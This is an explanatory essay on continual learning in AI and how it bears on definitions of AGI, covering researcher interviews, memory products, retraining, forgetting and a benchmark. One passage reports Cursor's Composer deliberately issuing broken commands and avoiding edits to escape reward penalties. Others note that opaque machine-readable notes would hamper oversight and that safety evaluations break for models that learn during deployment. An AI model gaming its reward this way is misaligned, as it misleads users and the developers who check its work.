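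Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning and Turing Award winner, started from a theory of the mind rather than from office work. In Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (September), he followed the computer scientist John McCarthy in defining intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. He also quoted Turing's wish for a machine that can learn from experience. By experience, Sutton means the lifelong stream of what a system senses, what it does, and what reward follows. A language model learns instead from records of what people did, and it does not change when something unexpected happens after its release. Patel objected that a model working on a mathematics problem often abandons a wrong approach and starts again. Sutton replied that the model is still not making a prediction about the world that events could correct.

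Sutton does not regard human learning as the standard either. He thinks that anyone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence, and that school is an exception, so nobody should base a theory of learning on it. He would consider human jobs the wrong starting point for a definition of AGI.

His main argument for learning after release is what he calls the big world hypothesis. The world is so much larger than any mind that nobody can put everything into a system in advance. People become useful at work by learning one particular part of the world, with its own clients and habits. In the later Sequoia Capital interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he adds that the world must be larger than any mind because it contains other minds, and that no simulation could have told him what the investors in front of him were thinking. By then he had founded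 a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Javed to build agents that learn from their own experience.

The big world hypothesis gives persuasive reasons for a system to take in local facts, but it does not settle how the system should store them. When an interviewer pointed out that chatbots now keep memories of their users, Sutton answered that the weights never change. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, agrees that continual learning is important but argues that a whole system can learn continually even if the language model inside it stays fixed. The learning definition does not specify how a system stores what it learns, so such a system could meet it.

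Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, has kept to the older definition. In Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy* (October), he recalled that when OpenAI started, AGI meant a system that could do any economically valuable task at human performance or better. He regards the usual exclusion of physical work as a major concession, and guesses that only 10% to 20% of the economy is work that someone could do from home.

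Karpathy gave poor learning ability as one of several reasons an AI agent can't be hired like an employee or an intern. Agents also lacked intelligence, could not handle enough kinds of input, and were poor at using a computer. He thought language models have no equivalent of sleep, when people seem to turn the day's events into lasting changes in the brain. He would also like developers to remove much of a model's knowledge and keep a "cognitive core" that knows how to solve problems. The core would still need some basic general knowledge, because it could not think if it had to look everything up.

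Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI and founded Safe Superintelligence, made learning part of the goal. In Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever* (November), he said the term AGI arose as a reaction to chess programs and other narrow systems that could do only one thing. People wanted an AI that could do everything, and training on text prediction seemed to provide it, because more of it made a model better at nearly everything. He thought that the idea of AGI and this kind of training "overshot the target". A human being has a foundation of skills but lacks a huge amount of knowledge, and relies on continual learning to acquire it.

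Sutskever would build something like a superintelligent 15-year-old, who knows little but is eager to become a programmer or a doctor. After its release, it would learn on the job by trial and error. Patel suggested that Sutskever wanted a mind that can learn every job, rather than one that already knows how to do them all, and Sutskever agreed. He called this superintelligence because he had just argued that AGI was the wrong word. The learning definition of AGI also tests whether a system can learn every job, but it requires only human learning ability, not superhuman.

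### Learning as the goal and learning as the means

Patel and Sutskever agreed readily in their interview, but they define AGI differently. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, published a week later, Patel defines AGI by competence, as a system that could, say, completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs. He thinks models need to learn on the job to reach that goal, while for Sutskever the goal is a mind that can learn any job.

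Suppose a system with frozen weights automates 95% of knowledge-work jobs because its developer trained it on each of them. It would be AGI by Patel's December description, but it is not what Sutskever wants to build. He wants to build a system he compares to a 15-year-old, which would not yet be AGI by Patel's description on the day of its release.

Patel's prediction would be wrong if companies automated most jobs with models that never learned after release, because AGI as he describes it would have arrived without the ability he thought was missing. In his reply to Patel, Ryan Greenblatt thought that something other than learning on the job already explained most of the models' failures. As of June 2025, he wrote, models working alone on software could not match a person who had three hours, usually because they were bad at acting independently or got confused. He conceded that learning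 might well be the obstacle in Patel's podcast work. The evidence for learning as the main obstacle thus came largely from one kind of job.

Patel also allows that continual learning may be only the latest obstacle to AGI. He writes that if someone had shown him Google's model Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain that it could automate half of knowledge work. Models have since acquired general understanding, learning from a few examples, and reasoning, each of which had looked like enough for AGI, but they have not automated those jobs. He expects to find something else missing after real progress on continual learning. That is reasonable if learning is an obstacle to AGI, but not if it is the definition, because a system that learned as people do would then be AGI, whatever else it lacked.

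Patel does not always keep the two ideas apart. The same essay describes "actual AGI" as billions of human-like minds on a server that can copy and merge what they learn, and approvingly quotes the researcher Beren Millidge on a core of learning that an actual AGI must possess. If Patel is right that nothing can do 95% of knowledge work without learning on the job, this switching does no harm, because any system that meets his competence definition will also be able to learn. If he is wrong, a system could meet that definition without being able to learn, and a reader cannot tell which meaning he intends.

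Sutskever is choosing what to aim for, so his position would still hold if frozen models did most jobs. He makes this choice because he thinks the usual idea of AGI sets a standard no person meets. This argument counts against treating AGI as another name for human-like intelligence, but it has little force against the Charter, which describes what a machine could do in the economy without suggesting that a person could do the same.

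### Any task a human can learn

The word "any" makes the learning definition ambiguous. It could mean that a system can learn whichever job someone picks, or that it can learn every job and retain them all at once. If each of 100 jobs takes 1,000 hours to learn, a person working 2,000 hours a year would need 50 years to learn them all, and by the end would have forgotten much of what they learned early on. Under the second meaning, the learning definition also sets a standard that no person meets, which was Sutskever's complaint against AGI.

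The first meaning is more reasonable, but people differ in what they can learn. Some could become surgeons but not research mathematicians, and others the reverse. A list of every job that some human can learn would therefore include more than any one person could learn, even one job at a time. A definition could include only what a typical person can learn, but this would leave out some of the most valuable work. Patel's December essay points out that a disproportionate share of the value in knowledge work comes from the best people, so comparing a model with the median person overestimates its value.

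Another option is to compare the system with the people who take up each job. It would have to learn surgery about as fast as a trainee surgeon and accounting about as fast as a trainee accountant. This seems the most useful version. But it has the same effect as the rule Morris and colleagues apply to performance, because the system has to match the learning ability of a whole workforce, not just one worker.

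It may be easier for a machine than for a person to learn all the jobs at once. In the interview with Sutskever, Patel suggested that copies of one model could take different jobs and pool what they learned, which human minds cannot do. Sutton is more cautious. He told Patel that knowledge absorbed from elsewhere might change a system in unwanted ways, and that you could "lose your mind this way". The definition also leaves open whether copies count as one learner or many.

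In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, question whether humans should be the standard for general intelligence. They sort definitions of AGI by whether a system must be able to do tasks or to learn them, and by which tasks count: all tasks, important tasks, tasks humans can do, or important tasks humans can do. They favour definitions based on learning, but deny that human learning is general. For example, they argue that humans are bad at chess and that Magnus Carlsen, the best human player, is good only compared with other humans. Computer programs that play far better than he does are not particularly hard to write.

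Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk had objected that this confuses general with universal intelligence. They held that a brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have limited time, memory and attention, and can therefore handle only a tiny part of all possible problems. Their answer is more relevant to the learning definition, since a task that would take a person a thousand years is not one a person can learn in any useful sense. But the definition doesn't require humans to be general, because it takes the human range as its standard, whatever that range is.

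Goldfeder and colleagues would drop the term AGI and aim for "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", which can learn to exceed people at any task people can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people cannot. They would measure it by how quickly it acquires new skills. They argue that this gives a definition based on learning a clear measure, whereas one based on performance needs an ever-growing list of tests.

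The measure is less clear than Goldfeder and colleagues suggest. A system might learn bookkeeping in 50 hours and nursing in 5,000, so giving it a single learning speed would require choosing which new tasks to try and how to weight them, just as with a list of jobs. They also leave open which tasks are useful enough to count. A learning definition does have the advantage of already covering jobs that do not exist yet. But Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that one system should learn everything, and they expect the best protein-folding system to be a specialist that does not also do laundry.

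### What the learner starts with, and what help it gets

Prior training can look like fast learning. Sutskever gives the example of two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique, and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. He and Patel agree that the second will have the better career, and he thinks that current models are like the first student, only more so. But if both students took a job writing contest problems, the first might learn it sooner because so little of it would be new to him. Someone who measured only how quickly they learned that job would then wrongly conclude that he was the better learner.

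The learning definition therefore needs a rule about starting knowledge. If it measures learning from the first day of the job, it ignores both what the model absorbed in training and what the human newcomer learned at school. If it measures from the beginning of training, language models fail badly. Patel told Karpathy that Llama 3, a model from Meta, had trained on about 15 trillion tokens. A person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need more than 85,000 years to read that much. Sutskever notes that 15-year-olds have taken in a tiny fraction as much and know far less, but know it more deeply. The same model could thus meet the learning definition by starting every job well prepared and still have low intelligence on Chollet's definition, which counts that preparation against it.

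People do not start from nothing either. Karpathy points out that a zebra runs after its mother within minutes of birth, an ability evolution must have built in. Sutskever says much the same about human sight and movement. Teenagers learn to drive in about ten hours, but he says that by age five he could already recognise cars well enough for driving. Comparing a system's learning time with a person's therefore also counts what evolution gave the person, which nobody knows how to express in hours.

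Measuring learning from a system's first day on the job is the practical choice, because an employer gains as much from preparation as from quick learning. But developers can train a system for jobs they have heard of, so its success in those jobs is weak evidence of how it would do in a job that does not exist yet. Sutton made a related complaint to Patel about research on language models. He said developers have trained the models on so much data that nobody knows what it included, so nobody can tell whether a right answer shows that they generalise.

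The kind of feedback matters as much as the amount of experience. Suppose a system reaches the standard in bookkeeping after 1,000 hours, but only if someone supplies the correct answer to every entry. A human newcomer also needs 1,000 hours but gets by with a colleague's remark every few days. The system has had far more teaching in the same number of hours. Patel distinguishes feedback from amount of experience in the interview with Sutskever, noting that the researchers Sutskever mentors learn from conversation and from seeing his code, without anyone setting them a series of tasks with checkable results. Sutskever attributes this to people's reliable inner sense of how well they are doing, which lets a learner driver know at once that they are driving badly. A fair version of the definition would give the machine only the instruction and comments that a newcomer ordinarily gets.

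The definition also has to state how long the learning must last. A system that learns a firm's rules by Friday and has to be taught them again on Monday has not learned the job, even if it passed a test on them on Friday. People also forget, especially what they seldom use, so the reasonable standard is what a person still in the job would remember. Patel's coding assistant would fail this standard within a single project.

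The last condition is cost, which could matter a lot by Greenblatt's figures. He estimates that a human brain does perhaps 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations in a lifetime, and wrote in 2025 that companies would soon spend 10²⁷ on training one model, more than 3,000 times as many. If a machine learned as efficiently as the best people and used no more computation than a brain, he argues, existing computers would be enough to make it vastly superhuman almost at once. So either machines will learn less from each experience than the best people do, or they will need more computation to learn as much. A system that needed more computation to learn as much would still be AGI under the learning definition, even if teaching it a job cost more than hiring someone. Oak Lab, by contrast, is aiming for a mind that keeps learning on 20 watts, less power than an ordinary laptop charger supplies.

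### A difference of degree or of kind

If current models learn more slowly than people under all these conditions, the cause affects how the gap might close. Greenblatt's view that people at work learn by something like reinforcement learning implies that models' learning differs from people's only in degree. A developer could train a model on the same signals a worker gets, such as a colleague's comments or the results of the work. For now, the model would still learn less well than the worker, partly because its judgement of its own work tends to become unreliable once training rewards it for judging that work favourably.

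Karpathy disagrees about how people learn, and told Patel that they hardly use reinforcement learning for intellectual tasks. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a problem hundreds of times, and training then strengthens every step of the successful attempts, including the mistakes. A person would never make hundreds of attempts, and after finding a solution would think about which parts had gone well. Greenblatt can answer this objection because he counts working out what caused a success as part of sample efficiency. On his account, a learner that reviews its work intelligently gets more from each attempt. Methods that work differently can therefore still be compared by the number of attempts they need.

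Sutskever thinks that people have a better method of learning. He argues that evolution may explain why they learn to see and walk so well, but it cannot have prepared them for mathematics or programming, which are too recent. Since people learn these reliably too, he concludes that they must have a more fundamental advantage. The argument works well against the idea that evolution built in each skill, but less well against the idea that it built in general habits, such as planning and persistence, which also help with programming. Sutskever says he has ideas about the missing principle but cannot discuss them, so nobody outside his company can judge them.

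These exchanges offer little practical evidence. Greenblatt suspected that further training on examples, with a little reinforcement learning, would solve Patel's transcript problem, and that no company had yet made this easy to use. Patel told Karpathy that his friend Andy Matuschak had tried to get models to write good flashcards using examples in the context window, further training and document search, and was never satisfied with the results. This is one person's experience, and Patel did not list reinforcement learning among the methods Matuschak tried, so it counts against only part of Greenblatt's remedy.

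Patel, too, expected the gap to close in stages. In June he predicted that companies would release a broken early version of continual learning before anything that learns as people do. In December he compared the problem to in-context learning, which developers have kept improving since GPT-3, and he expected other companies to copy and improve the first version soon after it appeared. A difference of degree would close gradually like this, although in June he had seen no obvious way to fit such learning into the existing kind of model.

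## How a trained model can go on learning

Patel could see no obvious way to fit continuous learning into existing models, yet a trained model can already improve after release by several routes. The update formula from *Continual Learning Exam*, written out in full, makes it possible to compare them:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

As before, θ stands for the weights, s for the material stored outside them, and e for the experience, which may be one conversation or the records of millions. U is the procedure that turns experience into a change, and it can range from writing down a user's correction to carrying out a training run.

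| Route | Weights (θ) | Stored material (s) | How long the improvement lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-context learning | Same | Same | Until the text leaves the context window |
| Notes and memory files | Same | New | Until someone deletes or overwrites the notes |
| Retraining on data from use | New | Same | Until later training overwrites it |
| Updating weights while running | New | Same | As long as the system keeps the new weights |

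### The context window

In-context learning changes neither θ nor s, so the improvement ends with the session. Someone who has written a paper with a language model must supply that paper again before starting a follow-up, as Infinite Faculty's *What are the real problems of continual learning?* points out. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) compares the model to a patient with anterograde amnesia, who keeps old memories but cannot form new ones.

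A longer window delays the loss but requires more computation. In the standard design, the model compares each new token with every earlier one, so the total work grows with the square of the length. Two million tokens take about 240 times as much of this work as 128,000. Models also use some positions in a long text much better than others, a second limit that Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Continual Learning in Transition*. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) makes the same diagnosis, that the evidence is in the window but the model's calculations do not carry it forward reliably enough to affect the answer.

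### Notes, summaries and memory files

A system can also save some of its experience to a file and load the file into a later context window. The weights stay the same while s grows. Most of the features that the leading laboratories had released as "memory" by late 2026 work this way.

From April 2024, ChatGPT kept a list of saved facts about a user, usually adding to it after a clear cue such as a request to remember a trip. OpenAI's *Dreaming* concedes that this could feel like talking to someone who took a few notes and forgot everything else. In April 2025 the company added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that draws on past chats without waiting for a request. A new version, released on 4 June 2026, also revises old entries, so that "going to Singapore in July" becomes "went to Singapore" after the trip. Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory*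 (2026) reports that accuracy over time rose from 52.2% to 75.1% on OpenAI's own tests.

Products for work go further, because they save methods as well as facts. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, gained a memory preview on 16 April 2026. According to Daniel Vaughan's *Codex Built-In Memory Deep Dive* (2026), the feature extracts useful points from finished sessions, combines them into files on the user's computer, and inserts them into later sessions. Vaughan writes that by September, a feature called Computer History could also detect workflows that a user kept repeating and suggest saving them as a "skill", a reusable procedure for the agent.

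Anthropic added memory to Claude Managed Agents, its service for running AI agents, on 23 April (*Claude Managed Agents*). Its own version of dreaming, which SiliconANGLE (2026) reported on 6 May, reviews past sessions on a schedule and reorganises the files. In Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, the customer Rakuten credits the memory feature with 97% fewer first-pass errors and calls it "continuous learning". The announcement doesn't explain how the comparison was made, so the figure shows that notes can stop an agent from repeating known mistakes, but not how well it would do on unfamiliar work.

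Notes have a practical advantage over weights because people can read them. A developer using Anthropic's service can trace a memory to the session it came from and return to an earlier version. Hou and colleagues see a general trade-off, in which material outside the weights is easier to write and inspect but the system recalls it less dependably. OpenAI's advice reflects this, since its Codex documentation, *Memories*, tells users to keep rules that must always apply in a separate instruction file.

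A note can also fail when the system does load it. Patel found that his coding assistant, Anthropic's Claude Code, reversed improvements because its summaries left out the reasons for them. Suppose he and the assistant had limited a program to 500 records at a time because larger batches crashed an old server. If the summary keeps the limit but omits the crash, the next session has no reason to keep the limit and may raise it to make the program faster. Asking the model to record its reasons would help, but nobody can record every reason, and whoever writes the summary has to guess which ones will matter.

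*When Memories Get Good*, a post on LessWrong, is more optimistic. It argues that writing summaries and writing memory files are the same task, because in both, a model compresses information for a later instance of itself. Laboratories already train models to do this well, so the post predicts that notes will become a useful kind of continual learning during 2026 and 2027. This is plausible for anything that people can put into words. In his reply to Patel, Greenblatt suggested that a model might instead pass on its internal numerical states, which could hold more information than prose. He warned that because people could not read such notes, using them would greatly increase the risk of AI systems acting against their developers' intentions.

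### Retraining on data from use

A developer can collect a large set of the model's interactions after release, with some measure of their success, and train the model on them. This produces a new θ for everyone, and it usually happens every few months, between versions. One of the people behind *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress, told Patel that companies could shorten the interval to a week and then to a day.

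*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the coding tool Cursor can update its model, Composer, in about five hours. Cursor releases a version of the model, turns billions of tokens of user interactions into reward signals, calculates new weights, checks them against a set of tests, and releases the result. It calls this method real-time reinforcement learning and, according to Daily Dose of Data Science, described it in March 2026. In a comparison between versions, the code that the new one wrote stayed in users' projects 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

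The reward signals are noisy, so each update needs a very large batch of interactions. Cursor can learn programmers' general preferences this way, but three comments a week from Patel to one editor would not provide nearly enough data. As a remedy, Patel considered having a model turn a few general comments into many practice problems with checkable answers and train itself on those. He thought this sounded very hard, and did not know whether it would work for different kinds of feedback.

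Models also learn to exploit the reward. When Cursor discarded every interaction in which Composer issued an invalid command, the model began issuing broken commands on purpose when it was likely to fail, to avoid the penalty. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalized for code it did not write. Cursor noticed both problems and changed the reward. Transformer warns that if a model updated on every piece of feedback, malicious users could easily teach it to be racist, and even well-meaning users might make it forget its original training.

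### Catastrophic forgetting

*Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) describes how neural networks forget quickly and drastically when they learn something new. Researchers had demonstrated this effect by 1989. It arises because old and new skills share the same weights.

A network with only two weights, a and b, can show how learning a new job may damage performance on an old one. Let its answer to an input x be a·x + b. In job A the right answer to x = 1 is 10, and in job B the right answer to x = 2 is 11. If both weights start at zero, training on A alone raises them to 5, which gives the correct answer. Training on B alone then lowers a to 3.4 and b to 4.2, which gives 11 as required. But the network's answer in job A drops from 10 to 7.6, because the second round of training didn't include A.

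The network could have done both jobs with a = 1 and b = 9, and training on the two jobs in alternation would have found those values. Developers use the same idea in replay, mixing old examples into new training. Erden (2025), in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, objects that replay becomes impractical over a lifetime of learning because the store of old examples keeps growing. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, studied a case of this problem at Bosch, where machines produced too much data to keep and models had to cope with 25 product configurations introduced over five years. Methods designed for continual learning cut cost-related measures by more than 40% relative to the alternatives, which included training only on the newest data.

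Hou and colleagues describe other remedies. Training software can penalise changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks, restrict updates to directions that disturb old skills least, or give each task its own weights. Reinforcement learning also tends to cause less forgetting than training on outside examples, because the model practises on its own attempts and so settles on a way of doing the new task that stays close to its existing behaviour. Size alone does not prevent forgetting, and in one experiment they cite, it became worse as models grew from one billion to seven billion weights. But some apparent forgetting is temporary. In another study, models had partly lost the habit of applying old knowledge rather than the knowledge itself, and keeping the lowest layers fixed prevented most of the damage.

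Sutton and Javed, the founders of Oak Lab, claim to have a more general solution. Sequoia Capital quotes Sutton as saying that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. Backpropagation is the standard calculation of how much each weight contributed to an error, which the training software uses to adjust that weight. Dohare, Hernandez Garcia and colleagues, including Sutton, showed in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (*Nature*, 2024) that networks trained this way on a long succession of new data gradually lose the ability to learn. Sutton and Dohare write in *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* that learning slows "eventually to a very low level".

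Continual backpropagation adds a step to training that repeatedly resets a small fraction of the network's least-used units to random values, so fresh units are always available for new learning. Researchers tested it on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and on reinforcement-learning problems. Only methods that kept adding random variety preserved the ability to learn indefinitely.

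This evidence does not address Sutton's claim about keeping old skills, because it is about learning new ones. Dohare and colleagues say that loss of plasticity is different from catastrophic forgetting. Resetting idle units does not stop new training from shifting the weights that old skills share, as happened in the two-weight network. It might even cause forgetting. A bookkeeping system that prepares tax accounts once a year could leave the relevant units idle for months, and resetting them might erase the skill before the next tax season. Oak Lab may have extended the method to deal with this, but the published experiments do not show that the published method prevents forgetting.

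### Weights that change while the model runs

Test-time training removes the gap between using a model and training it. Any text a user supplies contains thousands of next words to predict, so the system can train on it while reading. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, write the basic step as

Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ − η∇ℓₜ(Wₜ₋₁)

W stands for the weights, ℓₜ for the error in predicting token t, and η for the step size. The symbol ∇ gives the direction in which the error grows fastest, and the minus sign moves the weights the opposite way. The weights gradually store what the model has read, so it no longer has to reprocess all of the earlier text.

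Updating after every token is slow, and a single odd token can make the weights much worse. Tandon and colleagues therefore average the error over 1,000 tokens before each update and keep the latest 8,000 in an ordinary window, so a document of 128,000 tokens produces 128 updates. To protect earlier knowledge, they update only some of the layers in the last quarter of the network and put a second, fixed layer beside each updated layer. During training, they simulate this process to look for starting weights that give the smallest errors after updating. With three billion weights, their model used long texts as well as a standard model did, and at 128,000 tokens it ran 2.7 times faster.

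These updates do not yet amount to learning a job. The model starts each new text from the same weights, so it does not carry over what it learned from the last one. *Continual Learning Exam* counts test-time training as contributing to continual learning only when the system keeps the useful changes. Predicting text is also a poor substitute for feedback on the model's work. A bookkeeping model could get better at predicting a firm's emails without learning that it had filed an invoice wrongly. Hou and colleagues describe a variant that rewards the model when its answer matches the majority of its own attempts, but this would reinforce any mistake the model makes consistently.

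Nested learning, proposed by Behrouz and colleagues, mostly at Google, is an attempt to make new knowledge last. They point out that in a standard language model, the attention mechanism responds to every token, while the layers that hold long-term knowledge never change after training. Their design, HOPE, adds parts that update at speeds in between. Fast parts adapt quickly but soon forget, while slow parts retain more, and the system can partly recover from the slow parts what the fast ones have lost. They tested HOPE on tasks such as learning a new language and answering questions about unfamiliar documents, and present it as a proof of concept. In September 2026, *VisionHOPE* applied the idea to models that process images and limited the size of each update to keep the process stable.

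No leading model could learn through its weights in this way when *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* appeared on LessWrong. Cost is one obstacle. The investor Tom Tunguz notes that if a model updates on each person's input, the provider has to serve everyone a separate model. Safety testing is another obstacle. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* explains that evaluators now test a fixed model, and their results hold until the next release. Cursor can rerun its tests every five hours, but a model that changed during every conversation would always differ from the version evaluators had tested.

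### How copies can pool what they learn

People can pass on a skill only by explaining or demonstrating it, and the pupil then has to practise. Copies of one model start with identical weights and can read the same files, so a company can combine what they learn more directly.

The simplest method is to share notes. In Anthropic's service, many agents can use one memory store at once without overwriting each other's entries. Dreaming then searches their sessions for patterns no single agent could notice, such as a mistake that several of them keep making (Anthropic, *New in Claude Managed Agents*, 2026). Cursor instead trains one new set of weights on the interactions of all its users.

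A company could also let copies learn separately and then merge their weights. Hou and colleagues describe a method that takes each copy's changes from the original weights θ₀ and adds them together:

θ = θ₀ + (θ_A − θ₀) + (θ_B − θ₀)

Suppose one weight starts at 0.50. Learning payroll moves it to 0.58 in copy A, and learning invoices moves it to 0.47 in copy B. Adding both changes to the original weight gives 0.55, which matches neither copy exactly. More careful merging methods discard small or conflicting changes, and would probably keep A's 0.58 here. Merging needs none of the original training data, but how well it works depends on how much the two skills need different values for the same weights.

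Pooling copies' experience is most useful for lessons that hold everywhere. If one client records income when it sends an invoice and another when the money arrives, an agent that mixes up their rules will serve both badly. Notes make it easy to keep such rules apart, and Anthropic lets developers give each user a private store alongside a common one for the whole organisation. Keeping the rules apart is much harder when weights are merged. Patel's prediction that one AI could learn every job by combining its copies' experience therefore depends on separating general lessons from local ones.

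### Whether it counts as learning

Erden calls the "learning" in in-context learning a misnomer, because learning ordinarily means permanently updating the system, and the model's parameters do not change. S&P Global similarly prefers to say that the model conditions on its prompt. By contrast, Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* counts any mechanism as learning, whether memory, revised instructions or new weights, as long as experience produces a lasting improvement. Hou and colleagues also use persistence as the test.

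Under both positions, an improvement that disappears with the session is not continual learning. They differ on whether saved notes count, which depends on what "the system" includes. A new entry in a memory file permanently updates the system, and so meets Erden's own criterion, if the system includes the model's files, but it changes nothing if the system is the language model alone.

Suppose a Claude agent keeps a firm's books on Anthropic's service. The owner corrects the date on an invoice, the agent saves the rule, and the following week it dates every invoice correctly.

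| What counts as learning | Has the agent learned? | With memory switched off? | Could the agent be AGI under the learning definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lasting change in the weights | No | No | No, however well it does the job |
| A lasting improvement in the whole system | Yes | No | Possibly, if it learns enough jobs at a human pace |
| Any improvement from experience | Yes | Yes, until the session ends | Possibly, but only with memory for jobs that take months to learn |

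Anthropic (2026) describes agents with memory and dreaming as "self-learning systems", which is accurate for the second and third rows but not the first. The second row fits the learning definition best, because that definition does not specify where a system stores what it learns.

There is still a good argument for caring about weights. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* suggests that changing them could let a model form new abstractions, whereas a model that learns in context mostly recombines what it already knows. Patel's saxophone lesson makes a similar point about skills that are hard to describe. If these arguments are right, a system that relies on notes will do well at house rules and badly at some crafts. Its results in those jobs will show this, so a definition that ruled out notes from the start would add nothing to the test.

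Even if saved notes count as learning, today's products do not learn the way people do. *Continual Learning Exam* ranks learning systems in five tiers by how much they decide for themselves. It places Codex and Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, in the lowest tier, where rules set in advance determine when and how the system learns. They also show signs of the second tier, since they can choose what to save. A system must reach the third tier to adapt its way of learning to an unfamiliar field without a new procedure designed by people. A system that could learn any job a person can would need at least that much independence, because nobody can design a procedure for a job that does not exist yet.

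## Measuring learning apart from prior skill

A good test score can come from learning during the test or from skill the system already had. Suppose two agents answer questions about a firm's ledgers, and by Friday both are right 85% of the time. If one was right 84% of the time on Monday and the other 40%, only the second has shown much ability to learn. Friday's score is p(n) on the learning curve. To measure learning, a tester must also know Monday's score, p(0), or choose tasks so unfamiliar that every system starts near zero. Continual Learning Bench measures the starting point, while ARC-AGI-3 uses unfamiliar tasks.

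### Gain and normalized gain

Asawa and colleagues published Continual Learning Bench in June 2026. Each task in it is a sequence of related problems, and the testers put every system through the sequence in two ways. In one run, the system keeps its earlier experience, whether in the context window, in notes or in some other form. In the other, it starts afresh on every problem. The gain on problem t is the difference between the two scores:

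g(t) = r_with(t) − r_without(t)

The same system attempts the same problem in both runs, so the problem's difficulty and the system's prior skill affect both scores. Subtracting one score from the other removes these influences and leaves the effect of experience.

The tasks have different units, such as poker winnings and the accuracy of a forecast, so Asawa and colleagues also divide the gain by the room left for improvement:

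normalized gain = (average with experience − average without) / (maximum − average without)

Here is an example with a maximum score of 100.

| | Strong system | Weak system |
|---|---|---|
| Average score without earlier experience | 80 | 30 |
| Average score with earlier experience | 82 | 51 |
| Gain | 2 | 21 |
| Room for improvement | 20 | 70 |
| Normalized gain | 10% | 30% |

An ordinary leaderboard would put the strong system ahead by 31 points, although the weak one learned far more.

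The division does more than put the tasks on one scale. If a system follows the learning curve p(n) described earlier, and its limit L is the maximum score, then

(p(n) − p(0)) / (L − p(0)) = 1 − e^(−γn)

and the starting level p(0) drops out. Normalized gain then depends only on the learning rate γ and the amount of experience. Real systems rarely fit this so neatly. Many stop improving well below the maximum, and prior knowledge can speed up learning as well as raise the starting point, because a model that knows how databases usually work also knows what to look for in a strange one.

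The choice between gain and normalized gain can change which system looks like the better learner. If the strong system had improved from 80 to 88, its gain of 8 would still be well below the weak system's 21, but its normalized gain would be 40%, higher than the weak system's 30%.

Psychologists have long distrusted gain scores, the differences between learners' first and last scores. Stake (1961), in *Learning Parameters, Aptitudes, and Achievements*, called them a crude, biased and generally unreliable measure of the ability to improve. Part of the trouble is that subtracting one uncertain score from another combines their errors. If each average in the table is uncertain by 3 points, the gain is uncertain by about 4, twice the strong system's gain. Asawa and colleagues reduce this noise by averaging over five runs of each task, with the problems in varying order.

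### Continual Learning Bench

The benchmark contains 301 problems in six sequences. The shortest sequence has 12 sales forecasts and the longest has 120 hands of poker. The others involve fixing bugs in one codebase, answering questions about a database, monitoring radio signals and estimating how long patients survive in a series of medical studies. Every sequence has hidden rules that a system cannot know from its training but can discover as it works through the problems. Two or three specialists reviewed each task to check that it was realistic and that experience should help.

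In the database task, a system answers 40 questions about a collection of Amazon product reviews. The testers gave the tables and columns obscure names and stored the prices of electronics in cents but other prices in dollars. The system may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its score is the share of those queries it doesn't use. A system that remembers where the data is should need fewer queries on later questions. Halfway through, the testers rename tables and reformat columns, so some of what the system has learned becomes wrong.

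The table shows seven of the twelve systems Asawa and colleagues tested. "Plain context" means the whole history stays in the context window. Claude Code keeps one long conversation and compresses it as it grows. The other three are dedicated memory systems: Mem0 extracts memories and retrieves the ten most relevant, the notepad is a set of notes that the model rewrites, and ACE maintains a playbook that it updates after each problem. The normalized score is the gain of a system with experience over GPT-5.4 without any, as a share of the largest gain possible.

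| System | Model | Normalized gain | Normalized score | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% (± 3.6) | 22.3% | $30 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% (± 5.7) | 19.0% | $39 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% (± 5.9) | 15.1% | $18 |
| Plain context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% (± 9.1) | 20.1% | $18 |
| Plain context | Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5% (± 4.1) | 10.2% | $50 |
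| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% (± 3.4) | 3.5% | $32 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% (± 2.5) | 4.6% | $63 |

Sonnet 4.6 with plain context came first on both measures, though its lead in gain over Claude Code is well within the margin of error. With the same model, the notepad did worse than plain context. ACE was the most expensive system and one of the weakest. The result for Mem0 is less clear. With GPT-5.4, it gained as much as plain context did, but its lower normalized score suggests that it started from a lower level, so part of its gain may only have made up for that worse start. Any gain measure has this weakness, because a memory system that makes a model do worse on its first problem leaves it more room to improve.

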